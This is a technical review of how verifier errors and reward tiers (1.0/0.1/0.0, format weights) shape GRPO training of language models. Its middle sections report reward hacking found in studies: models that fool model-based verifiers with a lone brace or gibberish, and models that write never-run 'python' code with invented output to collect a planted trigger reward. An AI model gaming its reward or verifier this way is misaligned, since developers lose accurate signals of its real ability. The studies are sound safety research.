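Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 98% in every case, so these verifiers produced few false positives. The paper's introduction gives an average recall of 86%, which matches the string-matching verifier's average on the four mathematics sets. Math-Verify averages 93% on the same sets. Recall was lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only those models can solve.

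The answer type matters more than the choice between the two symbolic verifiers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used Math-Verify only on problems with integer answers and checked 200 of the verdicts by hand. Of these, 195 were right, and the other five rejected correct answers because they were outside a box, which is an extraction failure.

Xu and colleagues report a much larger figure, 38.5%, but it is the share of rejected answers that were correct, not the share of correct answers that were rejected. They collected 226,000 boxed answers that a tool called Prime Verifier had rejected, and two language models agreed that 87,000 of them were correct. If a verifier accepts 800 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and 77 of the 200 it rejects are also correct, then 38.5% of its rejections are wrong, but it has rejected only 77 of 877 correct answers, or 8.8%.

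The most common cause was natural language in the answer or the reference, such as "odd" against "Any odd number of participants". Formatting and notation were the next most common.

### What false negatives do to training

When the verifier rejects a correct rollout, GRPO discourages it as strongly as a wrong one, as with the Countdown answer that lacked its tags. If the verifier rejects every correct rollout in a group, the group contributes nothing to the update.

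Xu and colleagues found many such groups in zero RL on hard problems. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for 50% of prompts, compared with 35% when a language model labeled the answers. They then trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, to review the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. TinyV added 6% to the training cost.

With TinyV, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B across four tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from HardVerify-Math, a test that the team built from problems with hard-to-verify answers, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The average on the other three rose only from 49.5% to 49.7%, but the team scored those with Prime Verifier, which could have missed correct answers in forms that only TinyV accepts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average on the same three tests rose by 1.6 points. The training problems also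 favoured TinyV, because the team had selected ones that produced false negatives.

Huang and colleagues tested a similar hybrid on the DeepScaleR problems. Math-Verify checked each answer first, and an off-the-shelf model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, rechecked only the answers that Math-Verify rejected. The average score on six mathematics tests was 57.3 with the hybrid and 55.0 with Math-Verify alone, but training took about a quarter longer. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a run, so part of the difference could be chance. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also compared training with the two kinds of verifier and found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to verify. Many DeepScaleR answers are plain numbers, which rules handle well.

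### How models fool model-based verifiers

A model-based verifier is a language model that judges whether two answers match. It can recognise that 45° equals π/4, but it can also accept text that contains no answer.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter reviewer from their hybrid on about 20,000 judgements. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. When it was used to train a model, however, the rewards it gave jumped after about 450 iterations, while GPT-4o's scores for the same model later fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. Its best checkpoint scored only 55.6. On another training set, training with the fine-tuned verifier gave a score of 55.5, compared with 58.7 for Math-Verify alone.

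The same team then tried 13 kinds of fake answer on a range of verifiers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted empty symbols 44.4% of the time. Larger models were usually harder to fool, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B still accepted 37.8% of one kind. xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning first, was the safest. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% of each of the six main kinds, and the trained model did not learn to fool it.

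A verifier's weakness matters only if the model being trained produces answers that exploit it. Lyu and colleagues predict which weakness the model will exploit first by multiplying how often it produces each fake answer by how often the verifier accepts that answer. If 2% of rollouts are a lone brace and the verifier accepts 60% of those, a training step with 256 rollouts rewards the brace about three times. The model learned to exploit a weakness in 12 of their 36 main runs, which used seven verifiers. The first fake answer to take over had the highest product in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

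All 12 runs used hard problems because GRPO gives a rewarded fake answer a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in its group are rewarded. In a group of eight, the fake answer's advantage is 2.65 if it earns the only reward and 0.58 if it is one of six rewarded rollouts.

These runs do not show how often a model would learn to exploit such a weakness in ordinary training. The starting model produced a fake answer in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on data that included fake answers. Three control runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation within 300 training steps.

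### Planting errors in an exact verifier

The effects of different errors are hard to separate with a real verifier. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) therefore chose a task that a program can check exactly and added errors on purpose. The task is to add and subtract decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with *DAPO* for 500 steps, using 64 problems per step and four rollouts per problem. The exact verifier also scored every rollout in the background, so they could compare the model's reward with its true accuracy.

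Some errors were random and flipped the verdict on a fixed share of correct or wrong answers. The others were systematic, meaning they depended on what the output contained. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems, averaged over 16 attempts each.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model, temperature 1) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
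| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in outputs that contain `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The sequence `\[`, which opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, was the most common formatting pattern under exact scoring. Rejecting it delayed learning, but the models stopped writing it and then improved almost as much as with the exact verifier. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

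The reverse rule, which rejects outputs without `\[`, left OLMo at 84.6%, about nine points below the result with exact scoring. OLMo may have needed more than 500 steps to catch up, so it is less clear that the rule only delayed learning in that run.

False positives were more harmful. With the numeric tolerance, the verifier accepted nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. Halving the accepted range to only above or only below the right answer made the results worse, even though the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at first. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided range pushes the model toward overestimating or underestimating.

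Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could already give nearly correct answers, did even worse. Its accuracy fell during training at every tolerance tested except 0.01%, where it levelled off. A generous tolerance that seems harmless in evaluation can therefore seriously reduce accuracy when used in training.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

Both trigger words guaranteed a reward. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then mostly solved the problem as before, but with "python", they wrote code that was never run and made up its output. One such output gave −33.054 for the sum above.

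Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here S_t is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and A*(y_i) is the advantage that output y_i would get from the exact verifier. A positive conditional advantage means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group. Suppose a group has two correct and two wrong rollouts, with exact advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. A trigger that appears in both correct rollouts and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. If it appears only in the two wrong ones, the value is −1.

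They then repeated the experiment on OLMo with dozens of three-word triggers, one run for each. Four examples show the pattern.

| Trigger | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

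Triggers with a positive value spread along with correct solutions, and accuracy then levelled off below its normal maximum. A common trigger with a negative value caused collapse. When the trigger was "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Rarer triggers with a negative value tended to die out before the model learned to exploit them. The instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it. Like the results from Lyu and colleagues, this means that a verifier that is safe for one model can ruin another.

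Calculating the conditional advantage requires exact scores and a suspected trigger, so this method cannot find unknown errors by itself. A team without an exact verifier could estimate the conditional advantage from a sample of hand-labelled outputs.

Using the exact verifier on some training steps partly helped. For errors that made learning level off, using it on one step in ten was enough to restore most of the progress. For "python", training still collapsed unless every second step used the exact verifier. The trigger usually remained in the outputs. Once every output contained it, the faulty verifier gave them all the same reward, so the model learned only from the steps that used the exact verifier.

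The main patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. All these tests used the same arithmetic task with deliberately simple errors, so they show what systematic errors can do but don't measure how often this happens in practice.

### Why studies of random errors are more optimistic

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a more reassuring conclusion with a mathematical model of GRPO. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The difference, J = TPR − FPR, is known as Youden's index. On average, a correct answer gets an advantage J/σ higher than a wrong one, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the probability of a wrong answer and η is the learning rate,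 p changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above zero, wrong answers eventually disappear, and verifier errors affect only how quickly this happens. A verifier that accepts 86% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones has a J of 0.85. When Rad and colleagues added random errors to the scoring of Python programming tasks, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. According to Egashira and colleagues, Lv and colleagues (2025) likewise found little loss of performance with up to 40% of labels flipped at random.

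The conclusions differ because a model can't learn to trigger a random error, since every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted. A systematic error always rewards some wrong answers, and training makes those answers more common.

This can cause collapse even when J is high, as an invented example shows. Suppose 5% of outputs contain "python", all of them wrong, and 20% of the rest are correct. The verifier accepts every correct answer and every output with "python", and rejects everything else. Its TPR is 100%, its FPR is about 6% and J is 0.94, so the equation predicts steady improvement. But outputs with "python" always receive a reward of 1, while the others average 0.2. Training therefore makes "python" more common and accuracy falls toward zero, even though J stays positive until no correct answers remain. The equation fails because it treats all wrong answers alike.

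The same distinction explains why systematic false negatives can be fairly mild. A model can learn to avoid a format that the verifier rejects, but it can't avoid random rejections. In the decimal task, OLMo reached 93.0% when the verifier rejected `\[`, but only 80.0% when it rejected half of all correct answers at random. This works only if the verifier accepts the answer in some other form. If it rejects every correct answer to a type of problem, the model learns nothing from those problems.

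## Setting the reward tiers

Answer extraction and comparison divide rollouts into classes, such as unreadable, readable but wrong, and correct. A tiered reward function then assigns these classes a few ordered values, most commonly 1.0 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a readable wrong one and 0.0 for an unreadable one.

### The branches of the Countdown reward

In condensed form, Oumi's copy of TinyZero's scoring function is:

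```python
def countdown_reward(output, numbers, target, format_score=0.0, score=1.0):
    equation = extract_solution(output)
    if equation is None:
        return 0
    if not uses_exactly(equation, numbers):
        return format_score
    result = evaluate(equation)
    if result is None:
        return format_score
    return score if abs(result - target) < 1e-5 else format_score
```

The function returns 0 only if the extractor finds no tags. It returns the format score for every later failure. The table shows what the function returns for the puzzle with the numbers 79 and 8 and the target 87, using a format score of 0.1.

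| Inside the answer tags | What the function finds | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| (no tags) | no answer | 0 |
| (empty) | no numbers | 0.1 |
| `I give up` | no numbers | 0.1 |
| `80 + 7` | the wrong numbers | 0.1 |
| `79 + 8 = 87` | a third number, 87 | 0.1 |
| `(79 + 8` | the right numbers, but Python can't evaluate it | 0.1 |
| `79 - 8` | the right numbers, value 71 | 0.1 |
| `79 + 8` | the right numbers, value 87 | 1 |

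Empty tags earn the format score because an empty string is not `None`, so the function continues to the number check, which the empty answer fails. PyTorch's version tests `bool(expression)`, which is false for an empty string, so empty tags earn 0. Changing `if equation is None` to `if not equation` does the same in the code above, but "I give up" inside the tags would still earn 0.1. Returning 0 when the number check fails would limit the format score to rollouts that use the right numbers.

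The row with `79 + 8 = 87` is a false negative. The prompt asks for an equation, which normally has an equals sign, so a model could easily write the answer this way. It would then get no more reward than a model that leaves the tags empty. Cutting the answer off at the equals sign before the number check fixes this. The function can also produce false positives. It allows any combination of digits, brackets and arithmetic symbols, and Python reads two asterisks as a power. With the numbers 2 and 3 and the target 8, `2**3` gets full reward even though powers are not part of the game.

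Copies of the code set different default format scores, 0.0 in Oumi's function and 0.1 in AReaL's *LLM Training for the Countdown Numbers Game*, an example for the AReaL training system. So a project that calls Oumi's function without setting the format score trains on correctness alone, even if its description lists reward tiers. A mistake on AReaL's page illustrates the middle tier. The page gives (7 − (5 − 3)) × 8 as a solution for the numbers 3, 5, 7 and 8 and the target 24, but the expression equals 40. Oumi's function would give it the format score.

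A guide for the training server TuFT, TuFT's *Countdown Reinforcement Learning (RL)*, has the same branches but can also replace the constant score with one that depends on the error. If y is the value of the equation and f is the format score, a wrong equation with the right numbers earns

$$r = f + (1 - f)\,\frac{1}{1 + |y - \text{target}|}$$

With f at 0.1, an equation that misses the target by 1 earns 0.55 and one that misses by 16 earns 0.15. The guide recommends this for rewarding answers that are close but not correct. In Countdown, however, an equation can be off by 1 and still need a completely different combination of operations, so the extra credit may go to an equation that is no closer to a solution. A similar problem occurred in the decimal task, where training with a numeric tolerance stalled.

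### Where 1.0, 0.1 and 0.0 came from

The scheme was in use a year before DeepSeek released R1-Zero. In *ReFT*, Luong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train models at ByteDance to solve mathematics word problems. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer if the extractor found a number, and 0 if it found nothing. The 0.1 applied only to datasets in which every answer was a number. They wrote that a partial reward can reduce the effect of sparse rewards, which most attempts never earn, and cited work from 2017 and 2022 that also used partial rewards. They did not explain why they chose 0.1.

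The scheme's spread to later projects is fairly well documented. *Implement Reward Function for Dataset*, a documentation page for the widely used training library verl, gives the same three values for GSM8K, and nano-verl's page of the same name repeats verl's description of the tiers word for word. Pan, Zhang and colleagues say in *TinyZero* that they ran their experiments on verl. In NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards*, one function has a default format score of 0.1 and a note that it behaves like the corresponding function in verl. Oumi's copy of verl's GSM8K function carries a ByteDance copyright notice and cites the *ReFT* paper as its reference, but its format score defaults to 0.0. The example in XTuner's code also sets the format score to 0.

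Sparse rewards are a problem in GRPO because the model can learn only format from a group without a correct answer. If a model solves a puzzle in 5% of its attempts, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer about 66% of the time.

An experiment in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) suggests that learning the format can account for much of the early improvement. One model was trained with GRPO on a format reward alone, and another on a correctness reward. They performed about equally well on two mathematics tests for the first 15 steps, but the format-only model improved almost no further by step 100. This supports using a format reward early in training, though a correctness reward can evidently teach the same format by itself if the model is sometimes right.

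TuFT adds that a constant format score prevents "all-or-nothing" learning at the start and encourages the model to meet the format and validity rules before it can solve the puzzles reliably. TuFT's code supports the claim about format but not the one about validity. An equation that fails the validity check earns the same format score as a valid but wrong one, so the constant score gives the model no incentive to use the right numbers.

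Two other reasons for the scheme's popularity are inferences from the numbers and the code. A readable wrong answer earns 0.1, so ten of them earn only as much as one correct answer. A programmer who already has an extractor can also add the tier by changing what one line returns. Neither reason favors 0.1 over 0.05 or 0.2. *CARFT* (2025), for instance, replaces the fixed 0.1 with a score from 0.1 to 0.3 that rises as the model's reasoning more closely matches the annotated reasoning in the training data.

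### Adding and multiplying the two rewards

Let c be 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise, and let f be 1 if the output meets the format rule and 0 otherwise. An additive reward is a weighted sum of c and f, while a multiplicative reward is c × f. If the format rule only asks for an answer that the extractor can read, c can never be 1 when f is 0, which leaves three possible cases:

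| Output | c | f | c × f | 0.9c + 0.1f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Readable but wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Unreadable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The columns for c and c × f are identical, so multiplying correctness by format changes nothing when the extractor already returns zero for unreadable output. The 0.9/0.1 weighted sum gives exactly the three common tiers, so in this case it differs from a tiered reward only in implementation.

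The schemes differ when the format rule requires more than the extractor does. The Hugging Face user yuccaaa shares a reward file in which the format check requires think tags followed by a boxed answer, while the correctness check looks only for the box. A correct boxed answer without think tags has c = 1 and f = 0. Multiplying the two rewards gives 0, while a sum weighted 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for format gives 0.9.

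Multiplication is useful when the second factor measures something that the first cannot. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, train models to search for evidence and decide whether it supports a claim. With only three possible labels, a model can often guess the right one. Their reward is

$$R = R_{\text{label}} \cdot w_{\text{validity}} + R_{\text{evidence}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The label reward is 2 for the right label, multiplied by the validity weight. For a claim that the evidence supports or refutes, this weight is 1 if the model cites all the reference evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. The evidence reward measures the overlap between the cited and reference evidence, from 0 to 1, and the format reward is 0 or 1. A well-formatted response with the right label and exactly half of the evidence earns 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. One with the wrong label and all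 the evidence earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. He and colleagues added the weight to discourage right answers reached by shortcuts, so ranking a poorly supported right label this low fits their purpose, but it would be a mistake in a reward meant mainly to produce correct labels.

### The ordering that a reward should preserve

When correctness is the goal, every correct answer that the verifier can parse should score higher than any wrong answer, however well formatted. Whether an answer is correct or wrong, following the format should never lower its score. If the reward is also meant to teach the format, a wrong answer that follows it must score higher than one that doesn't.

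An additive reward preserves the first ordering only if the correctness weight exceeds the sum of the format weights. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (Sadhu and Cooper, 2026) meets this condition by adding 0.2 times a format term to an answer reward of 0 or 1. Its parser can also read some answers outside the expected block, so a correct answer in the wrong place may still earn 1. DeepSeek-R1-Zero weights correctness and format equally, so it does not meet the condition, and neither does Fireworks AI's *Math with Formatting Example*, which typically averages the two scores.

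Pradipta's bachelor's thesis, *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, makes format a precondition for any reward. An output that follows the format rule earns 0.2, plus 0.8 if the answer is correct, and an output that breaks the rule earns 0. The resulting levels of 1, 0.2 and 0 are close to the common tiers. *MiniOpt* (2026), on optimization problems, uses an accuracy reward of 2 for a correct solution, −1.5 for an incorrect one and −2, apparently, for invalid output.

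The table gives each scheme's score for the four combinations of correctness and format. "Unread" means the extractor finds no answer in the badly formatted output.

| Scheme | Correct, good format | Correct, bad format | Wrong, good format | Wrong, bad format | Readable correct answers always above wrong ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers (Luong and colleagues; AReaL) | 1 | 0, unread | 0.1 | 0 | yes |
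| 0.9/0.1 sum (format weight as in yuccaaa) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | yes |
| Answer plus 0.2 format (Sadhu and Cooper) | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | yes |
| Equal-weight sum (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no, tie |
| Average (Fireworks AI) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no, tie |
| Negative penalties (*MiniOpt*) | 2 | −2, unread | −1.5 | −2 | yes |
| Precondition (Pradipta) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | no |
| Correctness only (*Open-Reasoner-Zero*) | 1 | 0, unread | 0 | 0 | yes |

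Pradipta's rule fails because it requires think tags as well as answer tags. A correct answer inside answer tags scores 0 if the think tags are missing, while a wrong answer with both kinds of tags scores 0.2. This trains the model to write the think tags even if that makes its answer wrong.

The tiered schemes pass the test only because it leaves out answers the extractor fails to read. In the group of four Countdown rollouts, "The equation is 79 + 8" without tags earned the same 0 as the two wrong equations. With a format score of 0.1, the wrong equations score higher than this correct one. No program can recognize a correct answer it can't find, but the format score makes extraction errors more harmful. So it is worth checking how many unread rollouts contain correct answers before adding a middle tier.

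Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so the minus signs in *MiniOpt*'s scheme matter less than they seem to. Adding 2 to each level and dividing by 4 turns 2, −1.5 and −2 into 1, 0.125 and 0, which would be almost identical to the common tiers if this were the whole reward. If other terms are added, the original scale still matters.

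The ordering is easier to break when a reward has many small terms. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) gives 2.0 for a correct GSM8K answer and up to 1.7 for five other features, such as having all the tags and a non-empty reasoning section, so a wrong answer can earn at most 1.7. For its programming problems, passing all the tests earns only 1.0, while the other terms add up to 2.1: 1.0 for non-trivial code, 0.5 for tags, 0.5 for valid syntax and 0.1 for non-empty reasoning. If the term for non-trivial code is all or nothing, a program that fails its tests can earn 2.1. This is as much as a correct but trivial program earns with the right tags and some reasoning, and more than the 1.5 it earns without them.

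A short test with invented outputs can catch such errors before training:

```python
lowest_correct = min(reward(r) for r in correct_but_badly_formatted)
highest_wrong = max(reward(r) for r in wrong_but_well_formatted)
assert lowest_correct > highest_wrong
```

The first list should contain only answers that the extractor can read. For the equal-weight sum, both values are 1 and the test fails.

A format weight can pass this test and still be unsafe. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) analyzes a choice between a behavior that sometimes earns the main reward and one that reliably earns a smaller auxiliary reward. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the first behavior has the higher expected reward if it succeeds more than 10% of the time. With GRPO, however, the paper finds that no fixed weight is safe at every success rate, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Below a success rate of 20% to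 45%, depending on the starting model, even a small auxiliary weight can lead training to the second behavior. This trade-off arises only when trying to solve the problem puts the format reward at risk, for example when longer reasoning might run out of tokens before the answer.

### Experiments on the size of the format reward

There is little evidence for any particular format weight. The most direct comparison is in *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025), which trains a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters to turn word problems about multi-stage decisions into mathematical models and working code. The paper gives one result, as a percentage, for each of five format weights on a test of 132 problems. The number of problems solved can be calculated from these percentages.

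| Format weight | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.7% | 52.3% | 58.3% | 53.8% | 48.5% |
| Problems solved | 55 | 69 | 77 | 71 | 64 |

With so few test problems, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points from the sampling of problems alone, not counting any variation between training runs. The 22-problem difference between weights of 0 and 0.2 is large enough to suggest that some format reward helped. The differences of six and eight problems between 0.2 and the neighboring weights are too small to show that 0.2 is best.

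Luong and colleagues tested the 0.1 tier on CodeLLAMA-7B. Accuracy on GSM8K was 75.28% with the tier and 74.40% without it, with one result for each setting. The difference is about 12 of 1,319 questions, which could easily be chance. The experiment was also a weak test of the tier's value in zero RL, because the model had first gone through supervised fine-tuning and could already solve some of the problems. It also answered by writing Python programs, so the 0.1 rewarded programs that ran and returned a number rather than a particular text format.

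Comparisons on other tasks give mixed results. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained a model to evaluate other models' responses, once with a format reward and once with that reward's weight set to zero, keeping everything else the same. The format reward raised agreement with the reference judgments by 6.8 points on JudgeBench and 1.8 on RewardBench, but lowered it by 2.7 on RMB and 1.6 on RM-Bench.

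*MiniOpt* compares its original reward levels with 2, 0 and −1. The new levels move the middle tier from 0.125 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy stayed almost the same, but the average training reward rose because wrong answers no longer received a penalty. Training reward curves therefore can't show which of two reward schemes produces the better model.

*MCP Bridge* (2025), on choosing software tools, uses one reward for format and another for the choice of tool. Qwen3-8B reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 73.4 when trained on either the format reward alone or both rewards, and 68.6 when trained on the tool reward alone. Qwen3-4B scored 67.1 with the format reward alone and 67.4 with both. Each figure comes from the best of several training algorithms, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward.

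*SEVA* (2026) varies the weights of two rewards on a fact-checking task, one for the model's process, including its structure, and one for the final label. Weighting process at 70% and the label at 30% gave the best F1 score, 69.0, with all outputs in the right format. With the weights reversed, F1 fell to 66.8 and only 85% of outputs had the right format. Because the process reward covers more than format, the experiment gives little evidence about how large a pure format reward should be.

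Pradipta's thesis has the most replication, with five seeds for each of three reward schemes on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The simple scheme, with a format weight of 0.2, reached 48.4% on GSM8K, while two more complex ones, with a format weight of 0.05, reached 22.8% and 29.9%. The gap can't be attributed to the format weight, because the complex schemes also added rewards for length and for avoiding repetition, and one rewarded phrases such as "Step 1".

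## How group normalisation rescales a small format reward

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a format reward of 0.1 has the same effect in some groups as a reward of 1, even though it is nominally one tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

### When 0.1 has the same effect as 1

Suppose all eight rollouts for a hard problem are wrong, but the extractor can read four of them. Those four get a reward of 0.1 and the other four get 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.05. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 for the readable rollouts and −1 for the rest. If four rollouts were instead correct with a reward of 1 and four were wrong with a reward of 0, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, and the advantages would again be +1 and −1. The training algorithm therefore receives the same advantages from a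 group with no correct answers as from a group that is half correct.

The reason is that any positive factor a cancels:

$$\frac{a r_i - a\mu}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the group mean and σ the standard deviation. When only format varies within a group, dividing by σ cancels out the size of the format reward. Sadhu and Cooper use a format weight of 0.2 with groups of eight, and in a group where every answer is wrong, 0.2 has the same effect as 0.1 or 0.01. The size matters only when the reward is so small that σ is close to the small constant that implementations add to it. With a constant of 0.0001, the format reward would have to shrink to 0.0002 before the advantages fell by half.

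Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how large the update is. If k of G rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, one GRPO step on that prompt is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The term s̄₊ is the average gradient that makes the rewarded rollouts more likely, and s̄₋ is the same for the unrewarded ones. Rewards of 0.1 and 0 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0, so the formula also applies to a group whose rollouts differ only in format. The factor in front is 0.5 when four of eight rollouts earn the reward and 0.33 when one does. A group of eight wrong answers, half of them readable, therefore gets a larger factor than a group with one correct answer. The change to the model also depends on how much the two average gradients differ.

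When a group of eight contains both 0 and 1 rewards, and no others, their standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommender systems, concludes from this narrow range that dividing by the standard deviation does little harm with 0/1 rewards but can strongly amplify fractional ones. Adding a 0.1 tier lets the standard deviation fall to 0.033, so its largest possible value is 15 times its smallest, up from 1.5 times. In that study, one run with fractional rewards diverged after about 850 steps, but a different model with a control on output length trained normally, so the paper describes the amplification as a worst case.

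*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the standard deviation helped when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. *RAGEN-2* (2026) likewise shows mathematically that updates are noisier for prompts whose rewards vary little. A rule-based format check has no random noise, but the extractor behind it can make mistakes. If eight wrong rollouts all use the format and the extractor misses one because of a trailing line break, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. Setting the format reward to only 0.1 doesn't reduce the effect of this mistake, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the reward's size.

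### A group with one correct answer

Now suppose that one rollout is correct, four are readable but wrong, and three are unreadable. The table gives the advantages for three sets of reward levels, listed in the same order.

| Reward levels | Mean | Standard deviation | Correct | Readable but wrong | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.175 | 0.315 | +2.62 | −0.24 | −0.56 |
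| 2, 1, 0 (equal-weight sum) | 0.75 | 0.661 | +1.89 | +0.38 | −1.13 |

With the 0.1 tier, the correct answer accounts for most of the standard deviation. The advantages of readable and unreadable wrong answers differ by only 0.32, compared with 2 in the all-wrong group, and training discourages both. The equal-weight sum instead gives the readable wrong answers a positive advantage. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training makes both the tags and the faulty reasoning in those four rollouts more likely.

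A readable wrong answer gets a positive advantage when its reward is higher than the average reward of the correct and unreadable rollouts. With levels of 1, f and 0, k correct rollouts and u unreadable ones, the condition is

$$f > \frac{k}{k+u}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 1/4, so a tier of 0.3 would reinforce readable wrong answers. A tier of 0.1 can't do this in a group of eight that contains a correct answer, because the right-hand side is then at least 1/8. In a group of 16, it can reinforce them if one rollout is correct and at least ten are unreadable. The equal-weight sum corresponds to f = 0.5, so it reinforces readable wrong answers whenever unreadable rollouts outnumber correct ones, which could easily happen early in zero RL.

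The 0.1 tier therefore acts mainly in groups with no correct answer, which can make up most of the data. At a 5% success rate, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer. If half of the wrong answers are readable, nearly all of those groups contain both readable and unreadable answers. Bay and Yearick estimate from recorded solve rates on 215,608 problems that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. Of these, a 0.1 tier can create a signal only in the all-wrong groups, because correct answers all score 1.

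The effect becomes rarer as the model learns the format, but it doesn't weaken. When 99% of wrong answers are readable, about 8% of all-wrong groups of eight still contain at least one unreadable rollout. If there is only one, it gets an advantage of −2.65, as in the trailing line break example.

### Four remedies applied to the same groups

Dr. GRPO (Liu, Chen and colleagues) drops the division by the standard deviation. Dynamic sampling filters groups by correctness. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises the correctness and format rewards separately. A schedule can lower the format reward as training continues. The table shows each remedy applied to the all-wrong group and the group with one correct answer.

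| Method | All wrong: readable, unreadable | One correct: correct, readable but wrong, unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, levels 1, 0.1, 0 | +1, −1 | +2.62, −0.24, −0.56 |
| Dr. GRPO, same levels | +0.05, −0.05 | +0.825, −0.075, −0.175 |
| GRPO with a correctness filter | discarded | +2.62, −0.24, −0.56 |
| GDPO, format weight 0.1 | +0.14, −0.14 | +3.71, −0.41, −0.69 |
| GRPO with the tier lowered to 0.01 | +1, −1 | +2.65, −0.36, −0.40 |

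The GDPO figures assume a training batch that consists of just these two groups.

### Dropping the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They call this a "question-level difficulty bias". They also removed GRPO's division by response length. Their experiments used a correctness reward of 1 or 0 with no format term, so they don't show how the change affects tiered rewards.

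In this calculation, Dr. GRPO weights the format reward by its actual size. The factor multiplying the update falls from 0.5 to 0.025 for the group in which half the answers are readable, and from 0.33 to 0.11 for a group with one correct answer and no format reward, so the group with the correct answer now has the larger factor.

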